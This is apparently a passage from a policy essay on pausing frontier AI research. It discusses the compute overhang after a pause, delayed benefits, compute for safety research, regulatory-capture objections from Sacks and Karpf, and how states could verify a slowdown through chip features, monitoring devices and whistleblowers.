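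A pause in training does not stop factories from making chips. If companies stopped research for a year and kept buying chips, they would have about 3.3 times as much compute when they started again. Their first new training run could then be 3.3 times as large as any before it. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year from all sources, so that jump would equal roughly half a year of progress.

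The extra chips would also speed up research after the pause. In Cotra's simple model, 3.3 times as many AI researchers and 3.3 times as much compute for experiments make research 3.3 times as fast. An interval that would have lasted 4.8 months would instead take about six weeks. Human-level AI would have existed for over 13 months in all, but nearly all the progress towards superhuman AI would come in the last six weeks.

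That is a good reason to end a pause gradually. Governments could release the extra compute in stages or, as Chan and colleagues suggest, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Suddenly lifting a 15% compute limit would cause a similar problem, because research would get more than four times as much compute. If companies also bought fewer chips during the pause, they would have less compute to release, but customers would get less computing power too.

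### Delayed benefits and gains for incumbents

A slowdown could postpone medical cures and other benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

If the benefits of AI would last a century and a one-year delay would lose one year of them, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of losing them all by more than one percentage point. This calculation treats a cure that arrives a year late as almost as good as one that arrives on time, but the late cure wouldn't help patients who die during that year. However, a slowdown doesn't have to reduce the benefits of today's AI. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get more than two and a half times as much compute.

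Safety research also needs compute, which could be taken from customers without delaying future models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts it to 51%. A 25% chance falls to 14%. For the same loss to customers, the tested rules that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance of catastrophe by at most one more percentage point.

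Gan's result suggests that the amount of safety research could matter more than the delay. But Gan assumes that more compute reliably produces more safety. If safety research depends mainly on having time to observe systems or deliberate, a longer interval would be worth more than Gan estimates.

Another objection is that the leading companies would gain. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to benefit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a post on a personal blog,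 adds that a company already earning billions of dollars would continue to do so while its competitors paused.

These are good reasons to keep Anthropic from setting the pace, but they don't show that the pace is safe. A limit on the most advanced research would restrict the leading companies most, and could help weaker companies catch up if it applied only at the frontier. Regulatory capture is more likely if the rules impose large fixed costs on everyone or let an established company decide who must stop. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and would leave AI companies liable for harm even if they complied. Both would make it harder for Anthropic to use the law to protect itself.

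### What an agreement between states would need

States would have little reason to keep to a slowdown if they suspected each other of continuing in secret. They would need a rule that inspectors could check, such as a limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research. They would also need a reliable count of advanced chips and a way to tell how those chips were being used without exposing commercial or military secrets.

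*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The proposals cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips. Engineers still have to build or thoroughly test some of the technology, and governments would need safeguards against its abuse.

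Using several detection methods would help if each could miss a violation. If six independent methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 98%. But inspectors could not attach devices to chips in a data centre they didn't know about, and its owner could avoid chips with built-in checks. If only the three methods that rely on people still worked, the chance of detection would fall to 88%.

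More efficient software would make violations easier to hide. If software became 512 times as efficient, as in the earlier example, a project that once needed 100,000 chips would need only about 200. That is far below the scale Baker and colleagues consider, so an agreement would probably have to limit research on algorithms as well as the use of chips.

States would also have to respond quickly. If research ran at ten times the earlier pace, a two-month dispute over an inspection would give a violator time for what used to be 20 months of progress. It would be safer to agree on procedures beforehand and to keep research slow enough for inspectors to follow.

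Smaller steps could come first. Amodei welcomes the hotline the US has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Chan and colleagues recommend sharing information about incidents, agreeing on norms for reporting early warning signs, and running war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. None of these steps would verify a slowdown, but they could give officials practice working together before they had to negotiate one.

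Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the US was serious. He would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race, while looking for ways to slow China down.
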